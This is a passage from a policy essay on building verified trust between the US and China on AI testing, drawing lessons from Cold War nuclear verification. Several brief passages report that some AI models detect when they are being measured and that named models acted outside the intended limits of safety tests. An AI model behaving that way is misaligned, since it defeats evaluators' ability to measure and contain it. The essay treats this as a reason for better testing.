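With controlled access, the recipient's own testers question the model under the developer's supervision, for example on a computer at the developer's office that lets them take away only agreed results. CAISI has such access to American models, but Chinese institutes do not. Controlled access shows how one version of a model behaves, even if the public cannot use that version. It also shows the testers how capable the model is, which is the main reason a developer would refuse.

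None of these checks works well for confirming that a company has *not* done something, such as training a model above an agreed size. The company could show inspectors one model while training another elsewhere. Inspectors would have to look at computing power instead, because frontier training needs large numbers of specialized chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates several ways to do so. Comparing a customer's declared use of chips with its line of business is fairly well established and unintrusive, but not very effective. Auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer would work better, but it is new and more intrusive. The paper suggests that methods developed to enforce American export controls could later be used to monitor an international agreement. That would save time, but Chinese officials may not welcome inspection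 tools that Americans designed to keep chips out of China.

More ambitious tools are still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway device that would record the network traffic of a group of AI chips, giving inspectors evidence of how the owner used them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, including chips that meter their own use and methods for proving what a training run did, are still in research and development. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses the technical feasibility of similar mechanisms but leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be the larger obstacles between Washington and Beijing. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial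 Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off.

| Check | What it reveals | What it can miss | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with published work | Whether the claim is plausible | A careful lie | Routine |
| Repeating a test | Whether the result holds for one version | Other versions, and different conditions of use | Routine for open-weight models; restricted for closed ones |
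| Third-party audit | Company records and practices | Determined deception | In early use; the two highest levels are not feasible |
| Controlled access | How an unreleased or unfiltered model behaves | Models the developer does not show | In use between CAISI and American developers; no public US–China arrangement |
| Verification of computing power | How much computing a company used, and perhaps for what | Undeclared chips, and whether a model is safe | Simple cross-checks exist; the tools a treaty would need are in development |

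The US and China have not agreed to limit training, so an exchange about test methods does not require the last row, though a deal to slow down together would.

### The 1988 experiment on nuclear tests

American and Soviet scientists once had a similar problem checking claims about nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred underground tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were complying, but the US Senate had not ratified the treaty, and from 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) trace these accusations largely to a faulty correction in the American calculations in *The Politics of Verification*.

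Seismologists estimated the size of an explosion, its yield, from the seismic waves it produced:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the measured magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants from past tests. The correction allows for differences in the rock. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. The Nevada formula had also overestimated a 1965 American test in Alaska, giving 300 kilotons when the announced yield was 80. From 1977, American officials corrected for only about half of the difference that the data suggested, which made some Soviet tests near the limit look like violations.

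By June 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had each given the other details of five of its large past nuclear tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited*. The Soviet Union had never provided such data before. Then, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to a nuclear test. The American test took place in Nevada on August 17 and the Soviet one in Kazakhstan on September 14.

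The Americans wanted to demonstrate an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. How fast the cable shortened indicated the yield. In Nevada, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the American test over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that measurements from distant seismic stations, a method American officials had called unreliable, gave 140 kilotons. Both figures were consistent with a legal test, because CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30 percent. For the Soviet explosion, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two seismic estimates and got 113 kilotons, well under the limit.

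Combining methods helps because independent errors partly cancel out. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor of K, van der Vink and Paine give the combined uncertainty as F = e^(ln K / √Z). One method accurate to within a factor of 2 could give a result anywhere from half to double the true value. Using two such methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and using three reduces it to 1.5. The gain depends on the errors being independent. Two AI institutes that use the same questions and the same AI judge share many errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

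The Senate unanimously approved ratification in September 1990. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making this possible and quotes the Soviet delegation's leader, Viktor Mikhailov, who thought that meeting American nuclear physicists had mattered more than the measurements. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle to further limits was always several American administrations' wish to keep testing, not measurement. CORRTEX needed a hole next to the bomb, so it could not detect secret tests or police a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw this as an advantage, since time spent on CORRTEX delayed a ban. The White House also turned down a plan for 12 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists lacked data from there.

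Better checks will not satisfy people who oppose the agreement itself. If a government keeps demanding new proof but refuses offers to collect it, more technical work is unlikely to help.

Scientists working unofficially moved ahead of both governments on seismic monitoring. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet nuclear test site. An American university consortium later began a larger network. In AI, too, research institutes could show that a check works before any government accepts it.

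### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

The 1988 contacts led American weapons scientists to visit Russia's closed nuclear cities in 1990 and 1991, and the laboratory directors exchanged visits in February 1992, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration*. The scientists started with basic research. *Doomed to Cooperate*, a Physics Today review of a book on the program, describes their later work on security and accounting for nuclear materials.

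Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, helped start the program. In *Epilogue* (Hecker, 2023), he argues that joint science built the trust that security work needed. He reports that nobody stole a Russian nuclear weapon, that little nuclear material went missing and that neither side compromised its secrets. But he is defending his own program, and the US government also funded nuclear security in Russia through other programs, so nobody can say how much the laboratories contributed to these results.

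US–Russian nuclear cooperation had already declined when the Ukraine crisis began in 2014 and both governments stopped authorizing meetings. By then Washington offered security work but withheld approval for science and nuclear energy, while Moscow wanted science and energy but no longer wanted security work at its own sites. Each government treated the work the other wanted as a favor. An AI exchange could stall in the same way if American officials wanted only incident reports and Chinese officials wanted only access to technology. Each meeting should therefore include something each side wants.

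Officials from six American agencies and White House offices controlled the parallel US–China exchange more tightly and kept it mostly to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) also shows how much friendly hosts can leave out. When Hecker visited China's weapons academy in October 1994, his hosts said China wanted to carry out a few more nuclear tests. He learned only later that the academy had conducted one that same week.

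The exchange ended in 1999 because a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox alleged Chinese espionage involving American warhead designs. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* counters that elaborate controls had protected American secrets from the start. A panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, but had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also noted that scientific contacts could help with safety and nonproliferation. Hecker says the government ignored that advice.

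A dispute over how to describe the earlier cooperation then blocked a full restart. In 2003 the Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter stating that it had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials could agree to "legal", but after the Cox report they would not write "beneficial". Work with a Chinese civilian institute resumed by 2005, but the exchange between the weapons laboratories never did. AI testers could guard against a similar dispute by signing a short record of what each side gained after each meeting. A later government might still reject the record, but it would make it harder to claim that only the other side had benefited.

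### Where AI differs

The American and Soviet governments controlled the bombs, the test sites and most of the experts, so they could promise each other access. Private companies build frontier AI, so a government that promises access to their models must first persuade or compel the companies to provide it. Unlike the weapons laboratories, these companies also compete for customers.

A correct finding about an AI system may not stay correct, whereas the yield of an explosion is fixed once the test is over. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. An exchange would have to attach an expiry date to each result. Some AI models can also detect that they are being measured, which a bomb cannot do.

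Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors can count missiles and seal containers, but a digital fingerprint proves only which file the testers used, not that the company has no other copy with the model's safeguards removed. Ease of copying sometimes helps, however, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, whereas a country could not send a bomb abroad for others to test.

### The case against cooperation

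Sceptics have good historical grounds to think that technical exchanges produce intelligence. The UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) records that both delegations to the 1988 experiment included intelligence agents. According to Hecker, three of the five Americans who visited China's Lop Nur test site in 1990 worked on foreign intelligence. Pan writes in the *Foreign Service Journal* that what visitors learned about the tunnels there later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. An AI tester could likewise learn a lot about a rival's best model from the tests the rival considers necessary.

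That suspicion is still strong. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) reports that Washington told its delegation to the May summit to dispose of everything it had received or bought in China, probably because it feared espionage.

Another objection is that cooperation would slow only the more open country. American developers face state disclosure laws, independent courts and a press that publishes leaks, so they would find it hard to secretly break a promise to hold back a model. A Chinese developer with official protection might find it easier. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Heritage Foundation analyst Harding (2026) advises American officials to doubt that guardrails will constrain China if nobody can verify or enforce them.

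Harding also fears that Washington could give up lasting advantages for temporary calm, and urges it to reject any agreement that weakens its controls on advanced chips. The concern is reasonable because the AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, where officials routinely exchange concessions.

Some Chinese commentators have the opposite fear, that AI safety is a pretext for holding China back. Asia Times (2026) quotes the columnist Chen Xia, who says Washington is using the talks to promote global rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. Chen expects no American concessions on export controls. The same article cites a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times that describes Washington as trying to prolong its lead because it can no longer defeat China outright. Neither text is official policy, but the American chip restrictions announced three days before the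 Shenzhen summit will have made their argument more persuasive in Beijing.

Former American officials reply that Washington also loses if it stops talking. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu says that through dialogue the United States learns where Chinese AI is going and where it has failed. She also mentions learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, so her argument could persuade a sceptic in Washington but alarm a Chinese official.

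A defensive version of the argument would be easier to make in Washington and Beijing. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Google's Gemini among the models that have acted outside the intended limits of safety tests. Each country therefore has a stake in whether the other's developers can contain their agents. The article sets low expectations for the talks because recent US–China engagement has mostly brought frustration, but it recommends building channels before the risks grow.

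The sceptics are right about promises that nobody can check. An agreement to limit training would be of little use with today's verification tools. Their case is much weaker against exchanging test methods, because the recipient can try a method and discard it if it fails. An organizer could ask whether each item would still be useful if the other side were acting in bad faith. A test for agents that break out of their environment would meet that standard, unlike an unsupported statement that a company's models are safe.

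Keeping chips and tariffs off the agenda of technical meetings would partly address the bargaining objection, although leaders could still link the subjects elsewhere. Each proposed practice should also bind American developers in ways they find burdensome. Otherwise, Chinese participants will have reason to keep suspecting that safety is a pretext.

### Signs of progress and failure

Friendly statements and the number of agreements are weak evidence of technical trust. Harding wants to judge summits by whether the two sides carry out their commitments, and supporters of cooperation should accept that standard too. The best signs of trust are actions that carry a real risk for whoever takes them. A company that volunteers an unknown failure therefore shows more trust than one that admits a failure reporters have already uncovered.

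| Sign | Progress | Failure | Public record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat meetings | The same testers return to unfinished work | New delegates start again, or meetings lapse | Unofficial dialogues have continued since 2019; the November official round is unconfirmed |
| An accepted correction | One side changes a score or definition after the other finds an error | Both defend their figures and stop sharing records | No known case |
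| An adopted method | One side uses the other's method and names the source | One side uses shared results as advertising | Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend testing that OpenAI researchers have published |
| An unwelcome disclosure | One side reports a failure before the other discovers it | The other side learns of it from the press | OpenAI and Z.ai have made public disclosures; no private warning between the governments is known |
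| A completed commitment | Staff are on duty and have exchanged a test message | New announcements replace unfinished work | The governments have agreed on the incident channel but not built it |
| Survival of a dispute | Technical meetings continue on schedule | One side cancels them in protest | The September talks went ahead 12 days after the distillation accusations |

By these signs, political contact has improved since 2024, as leaders and ministers have kept talking during disputes. But there is no public evidence that technical trust between the governments has grown. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have not corrected each other's work in public.

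The record among researchers is somewhat better. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and this includes work on AI safety. Joint papers show that they can work together, but not that an institute in one country would believe a confidential report from the other. Chinese developers' adoption of OpenAI's published method is also only modest evidence of trust, because they could read it without any exchange.

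Organizers should choose the signs of growing trust before the first meeting, so that nobody can redefine success later. The 1988 experiment suggests that a year is a reasonable deadline, since American and Soviet specialists met in Geneva in 1987 and were measuring each other's explosions the following year. If American and Chinese testers have met for a year without reproducing any of each other's results or correcting an error, the organizers should change the participants or the subject before holding more meetings.
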